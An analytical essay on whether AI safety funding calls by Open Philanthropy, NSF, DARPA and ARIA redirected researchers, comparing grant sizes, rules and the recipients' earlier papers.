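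### The 2021 call

In late 2021 Open Philanthropy published its own list, inviting proposals in four areas: measuring the risks of AI systems, helping people give useful feedback on tasks they can't easily judge, understanding how neural networks work internally, and making AI truthful. All projects had to involve deep learning, which was largely absent from the 2015 round. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over two years.

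Applicants also had to explain how a successful result would reduce the risk that AI systems take power from people, and Open Philanthropy promised to examine these explanations critically. This was a sensible response to its worry in 2017 that researchers were presenting their usual work as AI safety, because applicants now had to justify the label. But a good argument for a project doesn't show that the applicant would otherwise have worked on something else. David Bau, for example, could easily explain why it helps to know what happens inside a neural network, but he had been studying that since at least 2017, when he co-wrote *Network Dissection*.

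Bau was one of the winners. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists 24 recipients and a total of $14,459,002. A later version, Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), gives a total of $16,604,737 and also lists 24 recipients, but with four academics in place of four people without a university or institute. If the later list is complete, the average award was about $690,000, nearly four times the average in 2015. A grant of that size, spread over two years, can support several students and a good deal of computing.

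Neither list shows who was new to alignment, but at least three of the 24 clearly were not. Wellman had a 2015 grant and belonged to the Berkeley centre, Fong had been a fellow, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had been Russell's student. Most of the others were known for work in language processing, statistics, robotics or general machine learning, so the call appears to have reached well beyond the people who already worked on AI risk.

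Two other recipients show why that isn't the same as redirecting them. Samuel Bowman of New York University was known for GLUE, a widely used set of language tests. After the grant he worked on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and he later led alignment research at Anthropic. That is a large change, but it began before the grant. In October 2021, before proposals were due, he had already warned in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that playing down what language models can do may leave people unprepared for the risks.

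Dan Klein of Berkeley is a better candidate. He had spent much of his career teaching computers to analyse grammar. Eight months after the awards, he and three others published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, which looks for the answer to a yes-or-no question in a model's internal activity, regardless of the model's output. This problem was new for Klein, and it fits the call's direction on truthful AI. But his co-authors included Collin Burns, the doctoral student who was first author, and Jacob Steinhardt, a 2015 grantee, and they may have brought the problem to him.

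Open Philanthropy did not offer renewals but said it might invite the best grantees to apply for more funding. It later gave Bau another $562,128 over two years, so in his case, at least, the funding lasted beyond one project.

### The 2023 call

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy announced two narrower calls for research, on what large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can do and how they will affect the world (Cotra 2023). The larger was for benchmarks, or standard tests, for agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a web browser so that they can carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

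Existing tests mostly covered self-contained questions, games or simple web tasks. Open Philanthropy wanted tasks from real jobs, with the hardest taking a human expert at least a few hours. It hoped that people who were sceptical and people who were worried would agree in advance on what a high score meant, so that the results would change some minds.

Open Philanthropy excluded tests of a system's values or alignment and tests of whether it refuses harmful requests, which is striking for a safety funder. It only wanted to measure how well agents performed when they did not refuse. It closed the call in July 2024 after funding $25 million in grants.

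Some of this money went to people who already built such tests. The call gave WebArena, a 2023 benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, as an example of an eligible project. Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon co-wrote WebArena, and Open Philanthropy gave his group $547,452 for a new benchmark based on the online work of software engineers, managers and accountants. Karthik Narasimhan's group at Princeton had released SWE-bench, a programming test, a month before the call opened. The group received about $1 million for a software engineering benchmark. Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking (2024)* records a grant of $1,052,500 to a group that Open Philanthropy had already supported in September 2023.

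These recipients already worked in the field, but the call may have slightly changed what some of them studied. In December 2024 Neubig and his colleagues published *TheAgentCompany*, which sets agents to work in a simulated software firm. Its subtitle nearly matches the name of the call. It uses methods from the earlier web tests, but its tasks are longer and closer to an actual job, as Open Philanthropy had asked. A funder can easily inspect a benchmark to see whether it got what it paid for, even if it can't tell what the researchers would have built otherwise.

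Critics noted that Neubig and Narasimhan also develop agents, and argued that a safety funder was helping to make AI more capable. Open Philanthropy had considered this risk beforehand and judged it real but smaller than the benefit of early warning. It expected most of the effort to go into measurement.

### An outside count of the grants

The 2023 call soon dominated Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety funding. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, written by an outside reader in autumn 2024, took Open Philanthropy's public list of grants, excluded those on policy and sorted the rest by research agenda. The list showed $28 million in technical grants for 2024 so far, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Total funding for other technical work fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023, and was projected to fall to $10.8 million in 2024.

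The count was made quickly, mostly from the names of the grants, and came with a warning that it contained errors. A member of Open Philanthropy's staff agreed with most of it but said that some approved grants were not yet on the website, so the count understated 2024. Another reader noted that Open Philanthropy paid for much of its training and recruitment from a separate budget.

The missing grants turned out to be large. Coefficient Giving later put its technical safety grants for 2024 at $46 million, which is $18 million more than the count had found. The evaluations in the count came to about $19 million. If none of the missing money went to evaluations, their share falls from 68% to

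19 ÷ 46 ≈ 41%.

In that case, about $27 million went to everything else, still less than half the 2022 figure. The two totals may be based on different definitions of technical work, but the shift towards evaluations looks real even on assumptions that favour the funder.

The staff member disputed that the shift was bad. In the count, evaluations were classed as an investment in future safety, separate from work that makes systems safer now. By that count, very little money went directly to making systems safe. Open Philanthropy answered that people will accept costly safeguards only after seeing what a system can do. That is plausible, though it depends on companies and governments acting on evaluation results.

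This concentration meant that the best-funded topic changed in about the time it takes to finish a doctoral thesis. Someone who took up interpretability for the 2021 call would have found much less money for it from Open Philanthropy in 2024, though the topic was back on its list in 2025.

### Stars, daggers and newcomers

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy published its most detailed list so far, a *Request for Proposals* (2025) covering 21 areas of technical research. Most involve attacking today's systems to find their weaknesses, studying how they might deceive people, or examining their internal workings, and a few are more theoretical. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million in five months and had substantially more available if the proposals were good.

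Open Philanthropy starred the eight areas it was especially eager to fund. It marked three others with a dagger, meaning that a proposal would have to clear a high bar, and left the remaining ten unmarked. It advised anyone choosing between several areas to avoid those with a dagger and ideally pick one with a star.

In Myers's terms, a star raises expected funding without making the grant bigger. Suppose an applicant has a 10% chance of winning $500,000 in an unmarked area and a 20% chance in a starred one. The star doubles the expected amount from $50,000 to $100,000. Myers estimates that moving a biomedical scientist one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase, so a star of this strength would mainly attract people whose work was already close to the starred area. Switching is probably easier in AI, and the areas on the list are close to one another, so the stars may still have led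 many applicants to switch between them.

Open Philanthropy also tried to make the first step easy. It invited people who had "barely thought about" the topics and told them to start with its explanation of the risks. A first application needed only 300 words, and Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks. By contrast, the application rules of the 2015 round had favoured specialists.

The grants could range from $50,000 to $5 million and pay for computing, a single project, a new research organisation or the start of a professor's laboratory. Laboratory start-up grants may have the most lasting effect on what someone studies, because a new professor who hires students and buys equipment for one topic will find it hard to switch to another.

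Coefficient Giving reports that it made over 200 technical safety grants in 2025, worth $157 million, more than three times the 2024 total. It attributes the increase partly to the call. It had decided that the field now lacked money and people more than promising ideas, and it simplified its approval process to move faster. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the combined total for technical safety, security and field-building at $351 million for 2025, and $352 million for August 2026 alone.

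None of these figures measure how many recipients were new to AI safety, and Coefficient Giving does not seem to have published a count. The total would also rise if existing recipients got bigger grants. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, says his staff constantly have to choose between expanding old organisations and helping to create new ones, which takes far more work per dollar but may achieve more in the end. Coefficient Giving could easily count the newcomers it reached, since it has the names of everyone who applied and their earlier papers are public.

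### One funder's view of the risk

When a single funder pays for much of a field, its beliefs can become the field's. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues trace many of the ideas behind AI safety to overlapping communities concerned with effective altruism, human extinction and the far future. They argue that these communities keep their ideas in circulation through their own forums, careers advice, forecasts, research and prizes. On this view, a grant programme run by people with the same outlook pays more people to work within their assumptions without testing them.

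Open Philanthropy saw part of this danger early. When it explained the OpenAI grant, it noted that an organisation which gets most of its money from one source may become dependent on that source and answer mainly to it. The funder must then either give advice that nobody else balances or leave the organisation accountable to no one. Open Philanthropy was comfortable with OpenAI, which had plenty of other funding, but acknowledged that this was less true of its other grantees in AI safety.

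Open Philanthropy's defenders also point out that much of its technical money went to academics outside the community that worries about human extinction. Blei, Klein and most of the other professors who received awards in 2021, for example, had built their reputations in fields with no connection to effective altruism.

But Ahmed and colleagues are concerned with assumptions, and new researchers can work from old ones. Every applicant in 2021 had to explain how their project would help prevent the failures Open Philanthropy described. Two of its staff wrote that the research would go better if applicants understood their views on the risks. A researcher who thought the main danger was biased hiring software, or a few companies gaining too much power, had no obvious way to apply. The call therefore brought a wider range of people into the field but kept a fairly narrow account of the danger.

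That isn't unreasonable, since any targeted grant has to define its target, and other funders can pay for other problems. It becomes a concern when there are few other funders. The fellowship was better in this respect because students could follow their own judgement. Three of the first seven pursued directions that Open Philanthropy had not suggested, which a funder has to accept if it wants independent thinking.

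### The neglect of theory

Some alignment researchers have nearly the opposite complaint, that Open Philanthropy went too far to suit mainstream academics by paying for experiments on current systems that universities can easily supply and reviewers can easily judge. They expect such methods to fail on AI much more capable than people. One plan is to have AI systems solve alignment, but the critics say people would first need enough theory to ask the right questions and check the answers. They also say that Open Philanthropy's large budget makes the whole subject look well funded, so other donors stay away, and that theorists take jobs in experimental work they don't believe in.

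In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy warns that many current techniques will probably break down as AI improves, and that the remaining obstacles seem to require "fundamental research toward a more principled theory". One starred area is the partly mathematical problem of estimating the chance of misbehaviour too rare to show up in tests. The call also lists the theory of why trained systems generalise as they do, but without a star.

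The daggers give the critics a stronger case, because two of the three mark conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, which are close to what the critics want more of. The high bar for these areas may reflect their difficulty rather than a belief that they are unimportant. Open Philanthropy describes this sort of reasoning as extremely difficult, and bad proposals may be hard to tell from good ones. But it also says that the list leans towards areas its evaluators know well, which supports the critics' argument that a funder with mostly experimental expertise will find experimental proposals easier to trust.

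The imbalance also has a practical cause. An expert on language models can start testing them for deception within weeks, using tools the laboratory already has, but would need years to become useful in the mathematics of agents that reason about themselves, and might never want to. A call that aims to bring in many researchers quickly will therefore do best with problems close to their existing work. To get more theory, Open Philanthropy would probably have to pay for longer training and accept fewer recruits, or give more to the few people who already work on it.

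## US government calls: explainable AI at DARPA and safe learning systems at NSF

American computer scientists depend heavily on government money, so a government call can reach people who would never have applied to the Future of Life Institute or Open Philanthropy. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the defence research agency DARPA have both issued calls that overlap with AI safety. NSF wrote to researchers about self-monitoring systems in 2015, DARPA ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021, and NSF opened a programme on safe learning systems in 2023, which Open Philanthropy partly funded.

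### A letter without a budget

NSF published the open letter *Self-Monitoring and Self-Assessing Intelligent Systems Research* on 28 August 2015, eight weeks after the Future of Life Institute announced its winners. The letter invited proposals on systems that recognise their own limits and "accurately predict their own breakdown". It listed five topics: measuring uncertainty about performance, self-diagnosis, ensuring that a system behaves properly after deployment, self-inspection and repair, and correcting a system that isn't behaving as expected.

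These topics are close to the near-term half of Russell and colleagues' research priorities, probably not by chance. Open Philanthropy reports that Stuart Russell argued for including language similar to the institute's call for proposals. Hector Munoz-Avila, one of the two programme directors who handled questions about the NSF letter, had approached Russell partly because of the open letter on AI. Open Philanthropy wasn't sure whether the grant round also played a part, but concluded that academics like Russell might have more influence on government calls than it had expected.

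The open letter therefore probably affected NSF's wording. It is harder to say whether NSF would have written to researchers without it. NSF cited growing interest among the researchers in its own programme, and some of them had come to the subject independently. In 2014, for example, Dietterich was studying how machines could model their own competence.

The NSF letter can't have changed much research by itself, because NSF attached no money to it. NSF called it "neither a special competition nor a new program". Proposals went to Robust Intelligence, an existing programme, where they competed with all other submissions for the same budget. NSF could return them without review if they fell outside the programme's usual scope. So a researcher who took up one of the five topics had no better chance of funding than before, unless reviewers happened to prefer the subject. Like the NIH's highlighted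 topics, the letter could influence research only by giving people ideas or by assuring them that NSF would welcome the ideas they already had.

NSF soon offered dedicated money for similar work through Smart and Autonomous Systems, a programme that began in 2016. It sought physical systems that can assess their own capabilities and limits and take ethical norms into account. One of its examples was a self-driving car that can detect when conditions are too bad for it to drive itself. *Smart and Autonomous Systems (S&AS)*, the 2018 version of the call, still covered unexpected situations but reduced the budgets. The programme closely resembles the letter, but this is weak evidence that Russell or the 2015 round influenced it, because anyone who builds robots needs such systems, whether or not they worry about advanced AI.

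### What DARPA wanted from explainable AI

DARPA began planning its explainable AI programme in 2015 and called for proposals in August 2016. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) defines explainable AI as systems that can explain their reasoning to a human user, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. DARPA had military users in mind. For instance, when software flags a video as suspicious, an intelligence analyst has to decide whether to report it, and it helps to know what the software noticed.

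DARPA pursued three strategies:

- Deep explanation changes a neural network so that it learns features people can understand, or adds a second network that puts the reasons into words.
- Interpretable models have a structure that people can follow from the start, such as a list of if-then rules.
- Model induction treats the system as a black box. It varies what goes in, observes what comes out, and builds a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way.

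Eleven teams developed explainable systems, including groups from Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, UCLA and the defence contractor Raytheon BBN. A twelfth team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation.

DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, offered contracts and similar agreements and ruled out grants. The teams worked to a common schedule of 18 months of demonstrations and 30 months of formal evaluations, with the Naval Research Laboratory as evaluator. This gave DARPA far more control over the teams' work after the award than a foundation has once it has paid a professor.

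The sums were also much larger than in the 2015 round. Oregon State University received $6.5 million over four years for eight professors, or about $200,000 a year for each. That is more than three times what the average 2015 project received per year, but a fifth of what Myers estimated for redirecting a biomedical scientist. If the other ten development teams got about as much as Oregon State, all eleven cost DARPA roughly $70 million, or ten times the whole 2015 round, though this is a rough guess based on one award.

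In its 2017 review, Open Philanthropy suggested that DARPA's programme might be related to the interest and press coverage around the 2015 round, but it had no specific information about a causal connection. The timing is consistent with one, since newspapers ran many articles about superintelligence in 2015. But DARPA had a simpler reason to act, because the military wanted to use the systems that worked best, and those had become the hardest to understand.

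Some people worked in both programmes. Zhongang Qi and Fuxin Li developed Oregon State's method for explaining trained networks, and Li had a 2015 grant to study when such networks make mistakes. This shows that a researcher could move easily between the two funders, but not that either programme led to the other.

### Explanation research before DARPA

Research on explanation was much older than the DARPA programme. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) says that people seem to be rediscovering a problem researchers have studied since the beginning of AI. Early systems reasoned by logic, so they could print out their steps, and researchers put a good deal of work into turning those steps into explanations. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for the programme, has a 27-page chapter on this history and a bibliography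 of about 60 pages.

Research on explaining modern machine learning had also begun before DARPA's teams started in May 2017. Gunning and Aha say that DARPA chose its three strategies because of promising research at the time, including a 2015 method for learning lists of rules and a 2016 method for explaining any black-box model. In 2016, Veloso and her colleagues published *Verbalization*, on robots that describe their routes.

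The growth that followed is harder to attribute. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation XAI to a 2004 paper and cites an earlier survey for the view that it became popular after DARPA adopted it. Gunning and Aha connect the growth in research to the spread of opaque methods. Both could be right, because a term can spread faster than the research it describes. DARPA deliberately chose "explainable" over "interpretable", "comprehensible" and "transparent", and its funding gave researchers who had used the other terms good reason to switch. A count of titles would therefore need to include all four terms.

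### What the DARPA programme changed

DARPA wanted revolutionary methods, but several teams adapted methods they already had to explanation. Charles River Analytics, a research company, built its explanations from causal models and probabilistic programming, which its team had published on before the programme began. The University of Texas at Dallas used a family of probabilistic models that it already specialised in and that includes ordinary decision trees.

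The larger change was that DARPA required machine-learning researchers to test their explanations on people rather than judge for themselves whether the explanations were sensible. Each team had to compare users who received explanations with users who received none or only partial ones, and with users of an ordinary system that could not explain itself. The teams measured whether explanations helped people predict the system's behavior, do their task better and trust the system only when trust was warranted. Oregon State's team included specialists in human-computer interaction as well as machine learning.

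In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from 2021, Turek, who ran the programme in its second half, counts about 12,700 participants in these studies. Turek reports that people preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of reading an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were more useful when the system was wrong.

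Some of the techniques also improved the systems themselves. One technique from Berkeley compares the parts of a picture that led to a decision with the evidence the system relied on in training, and can then correct the decision. It raised accuracy in identifying similar-looking birds from 82.3% to 85.0% and aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9%.

Other results were discouraging. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) report in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that many game-playing systems that seemed to perform well were so fragile that there was little point in explaining them. They also found that people formed "fantastically wrong" ideas of how a system worked and were slow to give them up. Oregon State's team titled its summary *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). DARPA had also hoped for a computational model of how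 explanation works, but the psychologists produced only descriptive ones.

For AI safety, these findings are arguably more useful than another explanation method, because they show that an explanation can please people without helping them. Computer scientists would have been less likely to produce them without a funder that insisted on user studies. The programme therefore probably changed many researchers' methods more than their topics.

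### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF's later programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), was much closer to what AI safety funders wanted. It offered $20 million over two years for research on systems that contain machine learning, from medical software and self-driving cars to general-purpose models. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million of this, and NSF presumably paid the rest.

NSF planned nine awards a year. Five would be Foundation projects of up to $800,000 over three years, and four would be Synergy projects of up to $1.5 million over four years. At the maximum sizes, this adds up exactly to the annual budget:

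5 × $0.8 million + 4 × $1.5 million = $10 million.

NSF ran the peer review and chose the winners. Open Philanthropy could only observe, with access to the proposals, the anonymous reviews and information from the winners' reports. Its employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. NSF asked only about safety, so its applicants didn't have to argue from Open Philanthropy's view of the danger, as applicants to Open Philanthropy's 2021 call had to.

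The call still reflected some of that view. NSF's list of failures to prevent included systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", a worry more common in writing on advanced AI than in engineering. NSF also said that safety might sometimes require looking inside trained models for behaviour that ordinary testing would miss.

### Rules against relabelling

NSF's rules addressed relabelling, which had worried Open Philanthropy in 2017, more directly than those of any earlier call. They excluded four kinds of proposal:

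- those that apply existing machine-learning methods without dealing with safety characteristics such as robustness, rare disasters or changing conditions
- those that study learning systems but not, at the same time, their safety
- those that improve safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on standard measures, such as accuracy
- those on protecting systems from attackers

The clause on side effects is the most important. Nearly any improvement to a self-driving car's vision makes the car a little safer, so without this clause a vision researcher could apply just by adding a paragraph about pedestrians to a proposal. Ermon's 2015 proposal might not have met this requirement.

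The clause on attackers has a different purpose. Research on attacks is clearly relevant to safety, and both the 2015 round and Open Philanthropy's fellowship had supported it. NSF probably excluded it because the agency funds computer security elsewhere. The exclusion would also have kept out many researchers who could easily have described their current work as safety.

Every proposal also needed four sections (Components, Rationale, Safety Plan and Validation), and NSF returned any proposal that lacked one. Suppose a team wants to study a delivery drone that uses a neural network to spot people. The Components section would describe the network and explain why the drone needs it. The Rationale would define "safe" in plain language, for example as a chance below 1 in 10,000 per flight of flying within two metres of a person. The Safety Plan would give the assumptions, such as daylight and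 light winds, and a method for checking how far the drone meets that standard. The Validation section would explain how the team planned to test the method, in simulation and on real equipment.

These requirements are hard to meet with vague promises. To be 95% confident of a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 from test flights alone, the team would need about 30,000 flights in a row without a failure, since

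0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05.

Few universities could afford that, so the team would need mathematics or carefully designed simulations instead. NSF wanted this kind of research, and a researcher who had only retitled an old project would struggle to produce it.

The rules make it hard to relabel other work as safety research, but they don't require the project to be new to the researcher. An engineer who has proved safety properties of aircraft controls for 20 years can fill in all four sections without changing direction.

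The timetable made researchers more likely to continue their existing work. NSF published the call on 27 February 2023 and wanted complete 15-page proposals by 26 May. Three months is enough time to write up an existing plan, but very little time to learn a new field, find collaborators in it and design a convincing test. NSF also judged how well qualified the applicants were for the work, as it does in all its competitions.

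### The first eleven projects

NSF announced the first awards in 2023. Eleven projects shared $10.9 million, an average of about $990,000 each, compared with about $181,000 in the 2015 round. The table groups the projects by the research community whose methods seem most important to each, judging from NSF's short summaries. Control theory is the mathematics of keeping a machine, such as an aircraft or a power grid, in the state people want. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a high score.

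| Research community | Projects |
|---|---|
| Control theory (4) | Princeton: a supervisor that monitors robots and intervenes; Virginia Tech and Berkeley: power systems under unusual conditions; Illinois and South Carolina: vehicles and robots that adapt to unexpected changes; Pennsylvania and Berkeley: connecting a system's design with its later use |
| Reinforcement learning (3) | Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State: safety guarantees for trial-and-error learning; Pennsylvania: learning that keeps to precise specifications; Virginia: rare scenarios that make self-driving cars fail |
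| Generative models (2) | Harvard: mathematical assurances for systems like ChatGPT; UCLA and Illinois: checking and enforcing limits on what a system generates |
| Formal verification (1) | Nebraska and Augusta: assessing the safety of autonomous systems |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs (1) | Wisconsin: recognising data unlike what a system learned from |

Several projects could go in another row. The Pennsylvania reinforcement-learning project and the one at UCLA and Illinois also use formal verification, so three of the eleven projects involve verification in some form. The Virginia project uses reinforcement learning to find dangerous traffic situations, so it is as much a testing project as a learning one.

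Seven of the eleven projects come from control theory and reinforcement learning, and most of those deal with machines that move or with power grids. Only two focus on generative models, although ChatGPT had come out three months before the call. None of the summaries mentions looking inside a trained model to find out how it works, even though NSF had invited such research. Researchers who do this work may not have applied, or they may have found it hard to promise a precise safety guarantee from methods that were still exploratory. If so, the rules that kept out relabelled work also discouraged researchers doing some of the newest work on safety.

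### Three projects and their leaders' earlier papers

The Wisconsin project most plainly continues earlier research, as its leader, Sharon Li, had been working for years on how to detect unfamiliar data. In 2020 she and three colleagues published *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, which computes a score from a network's outputs to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (2022), by Li and three others, trains a detector on the unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar data that a system encounters after deployment. According to NSF's summary, the new project will develop algorithms that detect unusual data to protect systems "deployed in the wild".

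Hoang-Dung Tran, who leads the Nebraska project, had also worked on its subject before. In 2020 he and his colleagues released NNV, a program that takes a range of possible inputs to a neural network, calculates which outputs they can produce, and checks whether any of them is dangerous. This check gives a yes-or-no answer, and the NSF project adds quantitative estimates of how likely a failure is. Tran had already started on this too, with *Quantitative Verification for Neural Networks using ProbStars*, which appeared in May 2023, the month proposals were due.

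The government had also funded such work before. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) describes plans to verify the safety of "learning-enabled autonomous systems" and to build monitors that detect when conditions drift from those in training. NSF used almost the same term four years later. A researcher in this area could have moved from one agency's programme to the other's and kept working on the same problems, with much of the same vocabulary.

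The project at Pennsylvania and Berkeley is harder to classify. In 2019 its leader, Nikolai Matni, co-wrote *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, about a controller that must experiment on a system to learn how it behaves without ever crossing safety limits. The NSF project addresses the same conflict between safety and learning in a less controlled setting. According to *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023), a four-legged robot will search unpredictable terrain, recognise situations outside its training, and balance staying safe against learning about them. The researchers will then use what it learns to design the next version.

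Matni's team also wants a theory of which data are most useful for safety. A robot learns more that it can use from slipping on a patch of oil than from walking across flat ground for an hour. This question goes beyond the 2019 paper, and the call may have encouraged it. NSF had asked for "end-to-end" safety, which usually means a guarantee for a whole system and not only its parts. Matni applied the term to the whole process of designing and using a system. It isn't clear whether NSF's wording gave him the idea or he fitted the wording to a plan he already had. He told Mallon that people were already doing versions of the work "ad hoc all over the place" and that the grant was an opportunity to make it systematic.

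### Did NSF need new people?

The first round seems to have done little to redirect researchers. Two of these three leaders proposed the next stage of their existing work, and the third started from familiar work but moved somewhat further from it. Three projects can't represent all eleven, but NSF's summaries of the others suggest the same pattern. The Illinois system, Data-enabled Simplex, is named after a 1990s design in which a simple, trustworthy controller takes over when a more sophisticated one runs into problems. These researchers already competed for money from NSF's ordinary programmes and from DARPA, so some of the work would probably have gone ahead anyway.

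However, NSF's goal was learning systems with precise, well-supported safety guarantees, and it never said that it wanted to change what anyone studied. Control theorists and verification researchers know more about such guarantees than almost anyone else. A language-model specialist who first took up formal guarantees in 2023 would have been a clearer example of redirection, but might well have produced worse research. NSF also hoped to create a community that combined the design of learning systems with rigorous reasoning about their safety, so it made sense to begin with experts from several separate fields. It required the winners to attend a yearly meeting and encouraged their students to come.

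Whether NSF chose its recipients well depends largely on whether guarantees developed for robots also help with the most capable AI systems, even if the grants changed researchers' topics little. A control theorist can often define safety precisely for a robot, such as never hitting a wall. Nobody has an equally precise definition for a chatbot that gives medical advice or an agent that writes software. If the guarantees don't carry over, the money still improved the safety of robots and power grids, which is useful but not Open Philanthropy's main concern about AI. The two projects on generative models are the most relevant here. The one at UCLA and Illinois tries to apply verification to systems that produce text or other sequences, which may be a larger change for its researchers than anything in the robotics projects.

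The awards may also have drawn students into the field. An $800,000 project over three years provides about $267,000 a year, enough to fund several students even after the university deducts overhead. The longest projects from the first round can run until 2027, so it is too early to know whether any students they drew in will stay.

NSF and Open Philanthropy have access to the losing proposals and their reviews, so either could compare the winners with applicants who narrowly lost. NSF required winners to start their project titles with "SLES" and to credit the programme in their papers, which makes the awards and publications unusually easy to trace.

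The second round's deadline was 16 January 2024, nearly eleven months after NSF published the call, and NSF had set aside another $10 million for that round. If lack of time kept newcomers out of the first round, they should be more common among the second round's applicants. The call covered only those two rounds from the start, so the "Archived" status now shown on NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* web page is weak evidence that NSF has lost interest in the subject.

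## British public programmes and the search for researchers outside AI safety

NSF's safe-learning programme drew heavily on engineers who already worked with robots, vehicles and power grids. Two British programmes sought a wider range of researchers, including mathematicians, economists, physicists and cognitive scientists. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government agency for high-risk research, opened Safeguarded AI in 2024 with a stated budget of £59 million. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which studies the risks of advanced AI for the British government, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025.

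### Why ARIA needed mathematicians

ARIA wanted numerical safety guarantees for AI systems, such as a proof that a system running an electricity grid has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever causing a blackout. ARIA (2024) noted that very little research money had gone into quantitative approaches to AI safety, and planned to spend the £59 million over four years on people from a range of disciplines.

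To get such a proof, people write a world model, a mathematical description of how the grid responds to changes in supply and demand. They also write a specification, which defines a blackout and sets the acceptable chance of one. An AI system then designs a controller for the grid and produces a proof certificate, an argument that the controller meets the specification in that world model. A simple program checks the certificate, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

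Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham leads a project on one kind of certificate, the supermartingale. This is a danger score that never rises on average from one moment to the next. Suppose the score can't be negative, starts at 0.001, and reaches at least 1 in any blackout. Then

chance of ever having a blackout ≤ 0.001 ÷ 1 = 0.1%.

The checker only has to confirm that the score has these properties. That is a big advantage over testing, which would take about 30,000 flights for the drone in the NSF example. But the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, so the proof doesn't cover storms if the model leaves them out.

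ARIA therefore needed a language for writing world models, specifications and certificates that would work for supply chains and clinical trials as well as grids. Designing one requires people who study category theory (how mathematical structures fit together), proof theory (what makes a proof valid) and probability. ARIA's theory teams were to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the language.

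The theory call opened in April 2024 with up to £3.5 million for the first year, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) listed 10 to 16 expected awards. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, including "Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics". Fourteen of the titles don't mention AI, machine learning or neural networks. These researchers didn't need to relabel their work, because ARIA had asked for their mathematics directly. A keyword search for "AI safety" would miss most of these projects, even though a safety programme funded them.

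### Two of ARIA's theorists

Comparing the first two projects on ARIA's list with their leaders' papers from the five years before the call shows how the money affected individual researchers.

Ohad Kammar of the University of Edinburgh leads the first, on the "core representation" for the programme. In *A Domain Theory for Statistical Probabilistic Programming* (2019), Vákár, Kammar and Staton showed how to give exact meanings to programs that make random choices. Standard probability theory doesn't work well when the output of such a program is itself a function, such as a random curve through some data. Kammar and Staton had helped invent a replacement, called quasi-Borel spaces, in 2017. The ARIA project builds on this earlier work of Kammar's. ARIA added some practical requirements, for instance that teams should be able to update a model piece by piece and keep track of the versions.

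Fabio Zanasi of University College London leads the second project. He works on string diagrams, in which boxes stand for processes and wires carry the output of one into the next. In *Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery* (2019), he and two colleagues showed how to calculate a causal effect, such as that of smoking on cancer, by cutting a wire in a diagram. In his ARIA project, he is continuing an existing line of work, which he didn't rename. He is looking for complete sets of rules for diagrams of random processes, so that a computer can turn any diagram into any other with the same meaning. In August 2024, three months after the call closed, he, Alexandra Silva and two others posted a complete set for a simple family of probabilistic programs.

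Staton and Silva lead other projects on ARIA's list, as do Filippo Bonchi and Pawel Sobocinski, who had written several papers on string diagrams with Zanasi. ARIA seems to have recruited a good part of an existing research community at once, although those researchers could go on asking much the same questions. At least one of the 22 leaders, Vanessa Kosoy, was already an AI safety researcher.

ARIA also funded six teams with backgrounds in economics, law, policy, the social sciences and practical philosophy to study how specifications could reflect society's values. Another nine teams would try the approach on practical problems, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

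### From power grids to secure software

ARIA then changed the programme twice in about six months. It had planned to give a single non-profit £18 million for the machine-learning part, and had offered up to five teams funding for three and a half months to write full proposals. In late 2025 it dropped this part and put more effort into the mathematical tools. It then cancelled the second phase of the practical projects and moved that strand to cybersecurity.

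ARIA says AI advanced faster than it expected. The practical projects were meant to show a safer way to give people access to powerful AI, on the assumption that developers might not make the riskiest systems openly available. ARIA now considers that assumption false. It published a revised plan in May 2026 and has since put £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. One deals with code on millions of Android devices, and another with containing AI agents. David Dalrymple, who designed the programme, became an adviser, and his colleague Nora Ammann took over as director.

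The new plan probably suits verification specialists better than newcomers. Specialists have worked on secure software since at least seL4, although using AI to write the proofs is new. ARIA still accepts proposals for this work on a rolling basis and wants teams that combine security, formal proof and AI.

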